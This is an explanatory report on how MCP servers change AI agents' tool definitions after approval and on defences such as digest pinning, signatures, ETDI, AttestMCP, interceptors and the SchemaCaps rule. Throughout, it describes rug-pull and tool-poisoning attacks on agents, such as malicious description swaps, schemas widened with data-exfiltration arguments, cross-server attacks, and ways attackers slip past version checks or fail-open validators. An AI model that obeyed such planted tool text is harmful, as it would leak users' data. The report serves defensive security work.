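Servers can have good reasons to change their tool lists, such as adding a user's tools after login or starting with only a few tools to save context. One reply in the *MCP* thread on Cursor's forum describes a server that adds Rails tools when it detects that the user is working with Rails, a framework for building websites.

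GitHub's MCP server adapts its list of tools to the user's permissions. If the user logs in with an older type of access token, the server hides the tools that the token doesn't permit. According to GitHub (2026), this reduces clutter and prevents calls that would fail.

Shorter tool lists also take up less of the model's context, which is measured in tokens (small pieces of text). GitHub estimates that a few dozen definitions can use 10,000 to 20,000 tokens before the agent starts work, and that a model is more likely to pick the wrong tool when it has several dozen to choose from. GitHub (2025) found that loading only the three to ten most used tools took 60–90% less context than loading its default sets.

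In January 2026, GitHub replaced its tools for managing projects with three broader ones, which saved about 23,000 tokens. To a client, this would look like a drastic change, because the old tools disappear and a new one, `projects_write`, can create and update project items. Permissions a user had granted by tool name would no longer apply.

Most changes come with ordinary releases. The same GitHub update added a `base_ref` argument to two existing tools to let the agent start work from any branch of a project instead of only the main one. This widens the tools' input schemas in the same way as the `webhookUrl` argument did in the test by Ameur and colleagues. They also counted 907 added tools in a sample of 604 server releases.

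An update can also make a tool safer. Kim and Kang found that version 1.3.0 of GitHub's server created public repositories unless the agent asked for a private one, while version 1.4.0 makes them private by default. A user who refused the new definition and stayed on the old version would keep the riskier default.

### The case for stable lists

One review of a tool list is enough if the list never changes, but a review can quickly become outdated. In Kraishan's census, at least half of the servers whose registry entries changed had their first change on the day the entry was published. This figure excludes the many servers whose entries never changed, and it covers registry entries rather than tool definitions.

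Stable definitions also make agents faster and cheaper. A client resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn, with the tool definitions at the beginning. With prompt caching, the model's provider keeps the part it has already processed and reuses it as long as the text matches exactly. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains that changing a tool definition invalidates the entire cache. If a server corrects one word in a description during a long conversation, the provider has to process everything again, so the next answer takes longer and costs more. The Model Context Protocol changelog gives prompt caching as one reason for asking servers to list their tools in a fixed order.

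The third argument is that agents work more predictably with tools that stay the same. Liu and colleagues wrote 201 tasks for 123 servers. They then had a model revise the servers' code in up to five rounds, imitating changes they had seen in real releases. Another model scored the agents' work from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 |
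| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 |

In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the tool's original description, it searched by city and found them all. The revised description mentioned another tool for looking up station codes, so the agent looked up one station in each city and missed the trains from the other stations.

These results probably overstate the harm, because the tasks suited the original tools better than the revised ones. In a smaller test with real releases, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the servers' current versions and 6.63 with older ones, so real updates may help agents as often as they hurt them.

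The evidence is stronger for changes made mid-task. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested 17 coding agents in workspaces that changed while they worked. In one group of tasks, a tool, its schema, the agent's permissions or the session protocol changed after the agent had started, and earlier calls stopped being valid. All 17 agents scored zero on these tasks, including those running Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. This supports keeping the tool list fixed until the agent finishes its task, but it isn't a reason to refuse updates between tasks.

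### How SEP-2567 settled part of the dispute

Before July 2026, a server could change its tool list during a session. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the text of SEP-2567, proposed removing sessions.

First, server developers couldn't predict how long a session would last. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one open from launch until the user closed the program. An online shop that stored the user's cart in the session could lose the cart before the next call in ChatGPT, or share it between unrelated conversations in a desktop client.

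Second, clients couldn't safely reuse tool lists. Any server might vary its list by session, so a client had to fetch every list again for each session. If an agent divided a job among 20 subagents and each used the same five servers, the client had to make 100 requests. With lists that don't depend on the session, it needs only five. Making sessions optional wouldn't have solved this, because a client can't know in advance which servers use them.

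Third, a session could hold only one of each thing. Subagents shopping for the same order need to share a cart but use separate browsers, which is impossible whether they share a session or have their own.

SEP-2567 recommends handles instead. A handle is an identifier that one tool returns and the model passes to other tools later. Alexander's example is a database server that used to reveal its `query` and `list_tables` tools only after the agent had called `connect_database`. With a handle, it works like this:

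1. The server lists all three tools from the start.
2. The model calls `connect_database` and receives an identifier for the connection.
3. The model includes this identifier as the `connection_id` argument whenever it calls `query` or `list_tables`.
4. If the model calls `query` without a valid identifier, the server returns an error telling it to connect first.

Alexander's reasons for the change have little to do with rug pulls, but the change also helps reviewers. A user who approves the database server can see on the first day that it offers a `query` tool.

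Alexander reports a survey to estimate how many developers would have to rewrite their servers. A language model classified how each of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers used the session ID.

| Use of the session ID | Share of servers | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| None in the server's own code | 90.0% | None |
| Standard code for directing messages | 3.5% | The updated SDK removes it |
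| Set up but never read | 2.8% | Delete one setting |
| Storing data such as a cart | 2.5% | Switch to handles or user accounts |
| Directing traffic through a gateway | 0.7% | Design a replacement |
| Linking login data to a session | 0.5% | Use another identifier |

Only the last three groups, 3.7% of the sample, used the session ID for something that mattered to how the server worked. But the survey didn't count how many servers change their tool lists. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output never had session IDs, so a local server that added tools after login would be counted in the 90%.

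Alexander also answers the objection that servers need the end of a session as a signal to delete old data, replying that clients ended sessions at arbitrary moments, so servers already relied on expiry times. Another objection is that models may garble or forget a handle. According to Alexander, current models reliably carry file paths and similar identifiers through a conversation. Forgetting is the harder problem, because clients summarize long conversations and the summary may leave out the handle. Alexander argues that the model would then have forgotten what was in the cart anyway. This is only a partial answer, because under the old design the model could still have checked out without knowing the cart's identifier. A server can help by offering a tool that lists the user's open carts.

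The last objection is about security, since handles appear in the conversation, where other people might see and copy them. Servers with user accounts should check on every call that the account is allowed to use the handle. Servers without accounts should make handles long, random and short-lived, because anyone who has one can use it.

Tool lists can still depend on the user's authorization, so GitHub can keep hiding tools from users who lack permission, and a server can still offer more tools after login. But the Rails server that adds tools partway through a connection would now have to list them from the start.

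### Loading definitions only when needed

Listing every tool from the start brings back the problem of limited context. Clients can now address this themselves with tool search. The model starts with a few definitions and a way to search for others, and the client adds a tool's full definition to the conversation when the model needs it. The server's list can stay the same.

Tool search is on by default in Claude Code and in GitHub's Copilot CLI, though Copilot skips it when there are fewer than about 30 tools. In Anthropic's tests on earlier models, tool search cut token use by 85% and raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy with large tool collections from 49% to 74%. It also preserves the prompt cache, because the client adds new definitions at the end of the conversation. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps the tool list from the first request for the whole conversation, even if a server connects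 or disconnects later.

GitHub's server also used to change its tool list to save context. Its "dynamic toolsets" let the model switch on groups of tools during a session, but GitHub removed them in May 2026. SamMorrowDrums (2026) explains in *refactor*, the notes to that code change, that the feature worked only on local servers, made the code more complex and was no longer in active use. Saving context is now a much weaker reason for a server to change its list.

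### Bharti's study of the official registry

Bharti provides the most detailed measurements of change over time, but they cover entries in the official MCP Registry, not the tool definitions that models read. A registry entry describes the whole server in at most 100 characters and contains no tool definitions, so every tool description on a server can change without its entry changing.

Bharti used 120 copies of the registry saved over 88.6 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. The copies covered 19,099 servers in all. Bharti computed one digest of each whole entry and another of its description, then checked when each digest changed.

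| Time since first check | Entries that had changed | Descriptions that had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable. The 89-day figures come only from servers listed early in the study, when the registry was much smaller.

These rates are lower than the daily figures suggest. On a typical day, about 1.465% of entries changed. If each change were equally likely to affect any server, the share of entries changed within 30 days would be

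1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 35.8%,

which is three times the measured rate. The calculation fails because the same servers change again and again. The most active 5% of servers made 61% of all changes, while about 75% of servers never changed during the study.

In Kraishan's census of the same registry, 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or web addresses. The servers that changed make up 21% of all 21,643 servers, which is close to Bharti's 89-day figure, although the two studies cover different periods and details.

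### Why checking the most active servers misses most changes

A few servers account for most of the changes, but a security company with time to re-audit only those servers would have missed most of the already listed servers that changed later. Bharti ranked servers by their description changes in the first 44 days and selected the top 5%. This group included only 19.3% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed later. Ranking by the first 60 days raised the share to 21.5%.

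Past changes help predict new ones. Among 3,492 older servers, 13.8% of those that changed their description in the first half of the study did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But few servers have a past change to use for prediction, since only 613 of 12,193 (5.0%) had changed their description after 44 days.

By a rough calculation from these rates, 50 of 1,000 servers have changed their description before, and about seven of them will do so again. Of the other 950, about 27 will change theirs for the first time. Checking all 50 finds about seven of the 34 changes, or about a fifth. Checking more servers doesn't help much, because the ranking contains no information about the other 950.

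The ranking also can't include servers that join the registry later. These accounted for about half of the servers whose descriptions changed, so the top 5% covered only about 9–12% of that total. New servers change more often. Among those Bharti could follow from the start, the rate of changes to entries fell by about two thirds between the first week and the tenth.

Bharti recommends checking a description again as soon as its digest changes, which would mean about 39 checks a day. A weekly check of the whole registry, at about 2,700 entries a day, would catch anything this missed. These checks would keep a scanner's verdicts on registry descriptions up to date, but they wouldn't detect a swapped tool definition.

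### Scan verdicts that were outdated when issued

Bharti also runs a commercial scanner, mcpindex.ai, which uses a language model to judge registry descriptions. Of its 18,543 current verdicts in July 2026, 747 (4.0%) applied to descriptions that the registry no longer published. An expiry date would have caught only 13 of these verdicts.

In 368 cases, the publisher had changed the description after the scan. The other 379 verdicts were already outdated when the scanner issued them, because it had been reading an old copy of the registry. Rescanning the same copy more often wouldn't have fixed those. The scanner no longer issues verdicts on descriptions from a copy more than 24 hours old.

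## What would pinning, signing and versioning prevent?

Pinning tool definitions would stop most silent changes to them, because the client would detect the new text and could block the tool until someone approved it. A signature would also prove who published the text, but a version number is only the publisher's own statement of which version it is. None of the three can detect a change in what a tool does if its definition stays the same.

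### From a definition to a digest

Suppose a client wants to pin a shortened definition of `weather_current`, which the server sends like this:

```json
{
  "name": "weather_current",
  "description": "Reports the weather right now in any city.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "location": { "type": "string" } }
  }
}
```

In JSON, the format of this definition, the order of the fields and the spaces between them make no difference to the meaning. The same server may write the fields in another order after a routine update. But a digest depends on every character, so the client first has to put the definition into a standard form. One published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), sorts the fields by name and removes the optional spaces:

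```json
{"description":"Reports the weather right now in any city.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"location":{"type":"string"}},"type":"object"},"name":"weather_current"}
```

The client then applies SHA-256, a public function that turns a text of any length into a digest of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest. The client stores the digest when the user approves the tool and repeats the procedure whenever it receives the definition again.

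The table compares a digest of the whole definition with one that covers only the name and description. The values are shortened and invented for the example.

| What the server sends | Digest of the whole definition | Digest of name and description |
|---|---|---|
| The approved definition | 4be1... | 91c7... |
| The same fields in another order | 4be1... | 91c7... |
| "any town" instead of "any city" | d20a... | 3f58... |
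| A new `webhookUrl` argument, same description | 7c96... | 91c7... |

Replacing "city" with "town" is harmless, but it changes the digest as much as a malicious instruction would. To show the user what changed, a client therefore has to keep the old text too.

In the last row, the tool now accepts a new argument, a web address it could send data to, but the digest of its name and description still matches. The sample code in ArkForge's *MCP Tool Description Drift* covers only these two fields, so it would miss the new argument.

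### Which fields the digest should cover

jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, compared 20 ways of computing a digest. The test made eight harmful and three harmless changes to tool definitions. These are the results when the client sorts the fields and writes out any part of a schema that the definition only refers to:

| Fields in the digest | Harmful changes detected | False alarms |
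|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Name and description | 2 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| All fields that MCP defines | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Everything the server sent | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 |

A digest of a tool's name and description missed changes that widened the input schema, relabeled a destructive tool as read-only or added a misleading display title. It also missed an added marking that makes the client copy an access token into an HTTP header, where network equipment can read it. Detecting an instruction hidden in a field that MCP doesn't define required a digest of everything the server sent.

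Without normalization, the digest of everything the server sent raised a false alarm for all three harmless changes. Sorting the fields removed one alarm and writing out the references removed another, and the digest still detected seven harmful changes. The third alarm came from extra spaces inside a text. To remove it, the client also had to clean up the text, for instance by deleting invisible characters. The digest then missed a harmful change that used such characters to display a description in a different order from the one the model reads. A client is therefore better off normalizing only the structure and accepting an occasional false alarm about spaces.

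All 20 methods missed the eighth change. The input schema of a tool for attaching files referred to a document on another website, and someone edited that document. The definition stayed the same, so no digest of it could change. A client can refuse to pin definitions that contain such references, or pin the outside document as well.

A developer can also compute the digest too late. The MCP Python SDK discards fields it doesn't recognize before passing a definition to the client, so a digest computed after that step doesn't cover them. If another part of the system gives the model the server's original message, the model could receive changes to those fields even though the digest still matches.

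jkelly-dev1 also tried five of the changes on two models, with six attempts each, and most made no measurable difference to what the models did. The main exception was a wider schema for an export tool, with a new argument for an outside web address. Claude Opus 5 refused all six times. GPT-5.6 Terra exported the records all six times, and although it left the web address empty, it included a ticket number that the approved schema didn't allow. The test is small, but it gives a reason not to rely on the model to notice what a digest misses.

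### When to compare, and with which server

A client can detect a change only when it fetches the tool list, and since July 2026 servers have suggested how long clients should wait between fetches. jkelly-dev1 simulated 12 calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that changed a tool definition once the client trusted it. The server suggested a wait of five minutes, and a client that accepted this was exposed on nine calls before it detected the change. A client that capped the wait at one minute was exposed on one call, and a client that fetched the list before every call was never exposed. During the exposed calls, the model was still reading the approved definition.

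The Python SDK limits the lifetime to 24 hours, so a client that accepts the server's value could go a day without checking. Fetching the list before every call avoids this but adds a request each time.

Some projects check tool definitions whenever developers change the project's code. DataStax's *mcp trust* describes a program called toolprint, which stores a digest of every definition in a file next to the code. On each change, toolprint fetches the current definitions, and the automated build fails if any differ. Developers can review the difference before they release anything, but the check won't catch a hosted server that changes between builds.

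The client also has to store each digest under something that identifies the server. In another of jkelly-dev1's tests, a second server used an approved server's name and copied its tool definition exactly. A client treated the copy as approved if it stored the digest under the name the server gave itself, but not if it used the launch command.

### What a signature and a version number add

A publisher signs a tool definition with a private key, and clients check the signature with the matching public key. In the format of Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, signing works like this:

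1. The publisher removes any existing signature from the definition, because a signature can't cover itself.
2. The signing program puts the rest into standard form with JCS.
3. It adds a label for the type of document, so that nobody can reuse the signature on another type, and signs the result with the private key.
4. It computes a digest of the standard form and an identifier for the key.

If the signature is valid, someone with the private key signed exactly this text. The client also needs a trustworthy way to learn whose key it is, since an attacker can create a key and sign with it.

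Signatures are most useful when the publisher keeps the private key away from the server. An intruder who takes over the server can then rewrite the description of `weather_current` but can't sign the new text. But old signed definitions remain valid, so the intruder could bring back an earlier version with a known flaw unless the client refuses any version older than the last one it accepted.

A tool's version number is just text in its definition. GitLab has built an MCP server that gives each tool a version number, such as 0.1.0. This helps when both sides are honest, because a client can request the version it supports. But a malicious server can change a tool's description without changing its version number.

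Under MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), the server decides how serious its own changes are. For some changes, the model updates itself without telling the user. If the server has added tools or arguments but old calls still work, the model mentions this at a convenient moment. If old calls would fail, it stops and asks the user to reconnect. This tells users of an honest server which updates need their attention, but an attacker would classify a malicious change as one that doesn't require telling the user.

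### ETDI

Bhatt and colleagues combined digests, signatures and versions in ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which they proposed in 2025. With the weather tool, it would work as follows:

1. The provider creates a pair of keys and makes the public key available to clients, for instance through a key registry.
2. The provider adds a version number and a list of required permissions to the definition, then signs all of it.
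3. The client checks the signature. If it is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, show a warning or block the tool.
4. The user approves the tool and its permissions. The client stores the version number, the permissions and a digest of the definition.
5. When the client receives the definition again, it checks the signature and compares the definition with the stored record.

The client asks the user for approval again if the tool's version number has increased or if its content has changed under the same number. The second check matters more because it catches a provider who rewrites the description without changing the version.

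ETDI is less clear about how to handle lower version numbers. The simplified code in the paper logs a warning and lets the client's developers decide whether to allow, warn about or block an older version. If they add no rule, the code stores the older version as approved without comparing digests or asking the user. A provider could then avoid the approval prompt by labeling a malicious definition 0.9 after the user had approved 1.0. A client can prevent this by asking for approval whenever the digest changes, regardless of the version number.

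#### Permissions through OAuth

ETDI can use OAuth, a standard for granting one program limited access to another, instead of relying on each provider's own key. A trusted identity provider confirms who the tool's provider is and issues a signed token. The token contains the tool's identifier, version and scopes (the permissions it may use). If `weather_current` needs another scope, its provider has to publish a new version and the user has to approve it. The identity provider can revoke the token if someone misuses it.

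This is close to the rule for browser extensions, but OAuth only limits access to services that check the token. In the wallpaper example from the same paper, the altered tool searches the user's documents folder. A local program doesn't go through an OAuth service to read files on the same machine, so the missing scope wouldn't stop the search.

For finer control, Bhatt and colleagues propose a policy engine, a program that decides whether to allow each call based on the tool, the action, the data and circumstances such as the time of day. It could refuse to let the wallpaper tool open a financial report, but only if the tool's request goes through the engine. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that someone would need to certify that servers and clients send every access request through the engine, and the operator of a malicious server has no reason to comply.

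They also suggest rules on which tools may call which others. These rules could stop one tool from triggering another with more permissions. But in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the agent never called the malicious fact tool, so the chain of calls would have contained nothing suspicious.

#### Changes behind the definition

ETDI requires a new version for any change in a tool's functionality, but the client cannot enforce this. The closest thing to a check is an optional digest, in the signed definition, of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests the underlying service accepts and the replies it gives. If the provider changes the contract, the digest changes too, and the client asks the user for approval.

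The provider also supplies this digest. A wallpaper service can start collecting documents without changing its contract, version number or signature, so the client wouldn't detect the change. ETDI therefore wouldn't reliably stop the paper's example of a rug pull.

Bhatt and colleagues support ETDI with a security argument, diagrams and demonstration code. They did not run attacks against it, or measure the delay it adds or how users respond to its prompts. They expect all of this to need work, and they list obstacles including key management, slower calls and getting enough developers to adopt it.

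### AttestMCP

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes and tests AttestMCP, another extension that uses signatures. Its certificates come from a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for others. Companies such as Anthropic and Cursor would each run one and recognize each other's certificates.

A server's certificate contains the server's name, an expiry date and the broad MCP features the server may use, such as tools. The server adds a code, computed with a secret key, to each message so that the client can tell who sent the message and whether anyone has altered it. The client warns the user if a server that has presented valid credentials before later fails to include them.

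ETDI signs the tool definition itself, whereas an AttestMCP certificate covers only the server and its broad features. Under AttestMCP, a server with permission to offer tools can still rewrite the description of `weather_current` and send it in a correctly authenticated message. Maloyan and Namiot list malicious content from a server with valid credentials as a limitation. Metere's proposed signed document doesn't contain tool definitions either, although the scheme also limits which of a server's tools the agent may call.

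AttestMCP reduced the overall success rate of attacks from 52.8% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios. The tests used four ordinary MCP servers, one server built for attacks, and three models that are now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B). The scenarios covered malicious content in data and tool results, attacks from one server on another, and prompts that a server sends for the client's model to answer. None involved a tool definition that changed after approval.

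Much of the improvement seems to come from keeping servers apart, which requires neither certificates nor signatures. The largest drop was in attacks from one server on another:

| Data flow between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed, as in MCP | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP asks the user by default, but Maloyan and Namiot report the same 8.7% success rate for this setting as for blocking the data flow altogether, so it is unclear which setting produced the headline result and how many tasks the agent could still complete. Maloyan and Namiot also assume that users read every prompt carefully, but warn that people may click "allow" out of habit.

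### SEP-1575, SEP-1766 and SEP-1763

Three proposals would bring some of these mechanisms into MCP. SEP-1575 covers tool versions, SEP-1766 covers digests, and SEP-1763 covers programs that inspect MCP messages in transit. In late November 2026, the official list of SEPs contained only accepted and final proposals and included none of the three, so the project had not adopted them, but it may not have rejected them either.

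MCProspero described SEP-1575 and SEP-1766 as active in March 2026. A version field would mainly help with compatibility, as it does on GitLab's server. It wouldn't stop a rug pull unless the client also checked whether the content behind the version number had changed.

SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool, according to *ADR-004* (2026), the design notes for MCP Hangar, a product that controls MCP traffic. The digests could be compared to check for changes. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026.

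Unless the client computes the digest itself, a digest from the server is no more trustworthy than the server's version number. If the client only reads the published value, a malicious server can send a new description of `weather_current` with the old digest. A client that can compute the digest doesn't need the published one to detect a swap, so the proposal's main benefit would be a common method that gives clients, administrators and outside reviewers the same digest for the same definition.

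MCP Hangar decided to support SEP-1766 before its adoption. An administrator has to approve each new digest, and the designers rejected automatic approval at first contact as a security risk. Each organization can choose to allow, warn about or block servers that publish no digest. Always blocking them would have cut off existing servers.

#### Interceptors

SEP-1763 proposes a standard for interceptors, programs that check or change MCP messages on their way between client and server. An interceptor can be a validator, which accepts or rejects a message, or a mutator, which changes it, for instance by removing a phone number. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* explains that companies now build their own gateways and filters for this purpose, and that these rarely work with one another.

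An interceptor gives a company one place to enforce its pins, though it doesn't prove anything about the tools themselves. Under the proposal, validators run before mutators on incoming messages, so when the tool list arrives, a validator could compare each definition with its approved digest and a mutator could then remove any changed tools. The company has to run the interceptor on its own side because a malicious server would skip the check.

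WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) describes a dispute among developers about whether to hide unsafe tools from the model or block calls to them. Those who favor hiding tools argue that an attacker can't get a model to call a tool that isn't in its tool list. Those who favor blocking calls prefer to judge each one, because the same tool may be safe with some arguments and dangerous with others.

Hiding the tool is the better defense against rug pulls, because blocking calls to the fact tool would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack.

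Some developers in the same discussion insist that a failed check should always block the request. A later draft makes this configurable through a setting called `failOpen`. With that setting on, an attacker who could crash the validator would get a changed definition past it.

SEP-1763 began as a public discussion in November 2025. The discussion closed on 22 April 2026 and a revised proposal, number 2624, replaced it, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026). WorkOS still called the original discussion open in July. The group working on interceptors lists an accepted SEP as one of its goals. Neither proposal was in the official list in late November.

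### Fixed versions in the official registry

The official MCP Registry doesn't let anyone alter a published version, which prevents some silent changes. An attacker who breaks into the publisher's account can't point version 1.2.3 to a different package, and anyone can compare that version with later ones.

The rule covers much less than its wording suggests, because a registry entry contains no tool definitions. What it fixes depends on the type of server:

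| Type of server | What the entry fixes | What can change under the same version |
|---|---|---|
| Local, from a package | The package's name and version | Libraries the package depends on, and online services it uses |
| Hosted | The web address | All of the server's code and tool definitions |

The rule also doesn't restrict what a publisher puts in the next version. It helps a client that has pinned a local server's exact version, but gives little protection to users of a hosted server.

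### Where each mechanism fails

The table shows whether a client would notice the problem in five cases, assuming that the digest covers the whole definition and that an ETDI client asks for approval whenever the digest changes.

| Case | Pinned digest | Signature | Version number | ETDI | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition is malicious from the first day | No | No | No | No | No |
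| An intruder without the signing key changes the definition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the intruder controls the server |
| The publisher changes the definition | Yes | No | Only if the number changes | Yes | No |
| A thief with the signing key changes the definition | Yes | No | Only if the number changes | Yes | No |
| The behavior changes but the definition doesn't | No | No | No | No | No |

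Pinning can make a tool that was malicious from the start look more reliable, since its digest matches every time. If an intruder added a malicious instruction before the user approved the tool, and the honest publisher later removes it, the client will warn the user about the repair. Signatures help when an attacker imitates a well-known company, because the attacker can't sign with that company's key, but an attacker who signs under another name passes the check.

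A publisher who turns malicious still has the signing key, so every signature is valid. Only the stored digest reveals that the definition has changed, and the user then has to recognize the new text as harmful. A valid signature may make this harder by reassuring the user that the change comes from the usual source.

A stolen key has the same effect until someone revokes it. Maloyan and Namiot propose that certificate authorities revoke a compromised certificate within four hours in an emergency, and that clients receive updated information every hour. But the publisher has to discover the theft first. An AttestMCP server needs its secret key to authenticate each message, so an intruder who takes over the running server probably gets the key. With ETDI, the publisher can sign definitions on another machine and keep the key there.

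The postmark-mcp theft is an example of the last case. The digests of the tools' definitions would have matched, and the developer could have signed every release. The package's version number did change, but a bug fix would have changed it too.

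## Can software tell a harmless change from a dangerous one?

Software can sort harmless changes to a tool's input schema from dangerous ones fairly reliably, because a program can work out which calls the new schema accepts that the old one rejected. It does much worse with changes to the tool's description, because someone has to judge what the new wording will lead a model to do.

A client could avoid having to judge which changes are dangerous by asking the user about every change, which works but requires many approvals. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) restaged a rug pull. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when a program outside the model checked a digest of the tool's description at each call. But Ameur and colleagues calculated that a client pinning whole definitions would have asked for re-approval 2,004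 times over 604 releases of 39 servers.

Such interruptions can also keep the agent from finishing its work. In the same replication study, GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) with no defense, but only 7 of 27 (26%) when a simulated user had to confirm its actions. The user was not confirming changes to tools, so these results are only a rough guide to how much re-approval would reduce task completion.

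### More power without breaking anything

Software developers already consider an update backward compatible if every call that worked before still works. A client could use this test and ask the user to approve only the updates that fail it. Most feature additions would then go through without a prompt.

Desktop Commander, a tool server that can run commands on the user's computer, shows the problem with this. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added a third, optional argument:

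```json
"properties": {
  "command": { "type": "string" },
  "timeout_ms": { "type": "number" },
  "shell": { "type": "string" }
}
```

Suppose an update to a tool lets the agent choose which shell runs its commands. A shell is the program that interprets a command and carries it out. Every old call still works, so the update is backward compatible. But if a company's filter for dangerous commands was written for one shell, the agent can now choose another in which the same text may mean something else, and the filter no longer controls what runs.

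Whether old calls still work and whether the agent gains power are separate questions, and a change can have any combination of answers:

| Change to the schema | Do old calls still work? | Can the agent do more? |
|---|---|---|
| A new optional argument, where the tool used to reject extra ones | Yes | Yes |
| A new required argument, where the tool used to reject extra ones | No | Yes |
| An optional argument becomes required | No | No |
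| Only the note explaining an argument changes | Yes | No |

### The SchemaCaps rule

Ameur and colleagues' rule, SchemaCaps, lets an approval carry over only if the new schema gives the agent no additional authority. An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how something runs. `shell` and `webhookUrl` carry authority, while a page number or a result limit does not.

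The client, not the server, decides which arguments carry authority. It can keep a list of harmless arguments, and it treats any argument not on the list as carrying authority. By default there is no list, so any widening counts as a widening of authority. An attacker therefore gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument an innocent name.

Let *S* be the approved schema, *S′* the new one and *K* the set of arguments that carry authority. π<sub>*K*</sub>[*S*] stands for all the combinations of values that those arguments can take in calls that *S* accepts. The change is non-amplifying if

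π<sub>*K*</sub>[*S′*] ⊆ π<sub>*K*</sub>[*S*].

In words, the approved schema must already have allowed every combination of authority-carrying values that the agent can send now. Backward compatibility goes in the other direction, requiring *S′* to accept every call that *S* accepts.

A missing argument counts as having the schema's default value or, if the schema states no default, a special value meaning "the server decides". Under Desktop Commander's old schema, that special value was the only one `shell` could have. The new schema also allows any string, so the new set of possible values doesn't fit inside the old one and the change is amplifying.

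When a server publishes a changed definition, the client applies the rule like this:

1. If the server's launch command or reported name has changed, the client suspends the tool.
2. If the client's own list newly marks an argument as harmless that used to carry authority, it suspends the tool.
3. If the tool's annotations now describe it as riskier, for example because it is no longer read-only, the client suspends it.
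4. If the input schema is unchanged, the approval carries over, even if the description is new.
5. If the approved schema contains conditions that the checking program can't analyze, the client suspends the tool.
6. Otherwise, the client checks each argument that isn't on its harmless list. It suspends the tool if an argument is new where the tool used to reject extra ones, accepts more values, has become optional or has a different default, or if the tool now accepts undeclared arguments.
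7. If it finds none of these, the approval carries over, and the client adds a signed entry to its log.

The client hides a suspended tool from the model and refuses calls to it. The user can approve the new version, approve it with tighter limits on the values, or reject it. The suspension ends automatically if a later release fits within the approved schema.

Step 5 is necessary because checking arguments one at a time can miss a change in which ones may be left out together. Suppose a tool requires either a project's number or its path, and an update drops that requirement. The agent could already leave out either one, but now it can leave out both and let the server pick the project.

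The rule also covers the removal of an argument and its default. Kim and Kang found that version 2.0.0-beta.32 of Microsoft's Azure server added an argument that controls access from the public internet. When a call omits the argument, the new version leaves public access off, whereas the previous version turned it on. If an operator returned to the older version, the argument would disappear from the schema, and a client using SchemaCaps would ask before letting the agent continue.

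Step 3 catches relabeling in only one direction. If a server relabels a file-deletion tool as read-only, the approval carries over, so a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools needs a separate check for that change.

### What the rule would have asked

To see how often real updates widen a schema, Ameur and colleagues collected MCP server releases from January 2025 to September 2026. They took up to 20 releases each of the official reference servers and the most downloaded third-party servers on npm. They installed every release and requested its tool list, which 604 releases of 39 servers returned. Comparing each release with the next one in the sample, they found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema had changed.

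Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened something. The most common widenings were new arguments on tools that had rejected extra ones, wider ranges of permitted values, and tools that began to accept undeclared arguments. A client that checked only for broken calls would have accepted all 412 silently.

| When the client asks | Re-approvals | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
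|---|---|---|
| The definition changes in any way | 2,004 | 0 |
| The input schema changes in any way | 1,197 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps finds or can't rule out a widening | 645 | 0 |
| Old calls may no longer work | 617 | 412 |

SchemaCaps produces only 28 more questions than the compatibility check, but about different changes. It accepts nearly 400 changes that the compatibility check would flag, mostly because they break old calls without giving the agent more freedom. The fairest comparison is with pinning the input schema, since neither method checks descriptions, and SchemaCaps cuts the number of questions from pinning by almost half. Every method would also have to flag the 907 newly added tools.

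If the re-approvals were spread evenly over the servers and the 21 months, a user with ten servers would get about eight questions a month under SchemaCaps and 24 if the client pinned whole definitions. The actual number would vary widely between users, because the official servers caused only 109 of the 2,004 re-approvals. One third-party server added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. A client could ask about all of those changes in a single question, but the count doesn't allow for that.

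Many of the 645 questions may still be unnecessary, because without a list of harmless arguments, a higher limit on search results counts as much as a new destination for data. Two of the researchers separately judged 176 arguments, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed that 76 of the 412 compatible widenings involved an argument that carries authority. The true number may be higher, because they didn't judge every argument.

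Ameur and colleagues also tried to recognize such arguments automatically by name, which reduced the questions from 645 to 413. But a quarter of the arguments this flagged were harmless, and it missed at least 40% of the arguments that carried authority, including one named `saveScript`. Avoiding reliance on names therefore means asking all 645 questions. They warn that even this many could lead people to approve without reading, and they haven't tested the rule with users.

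### Where SchemaCaps falls short

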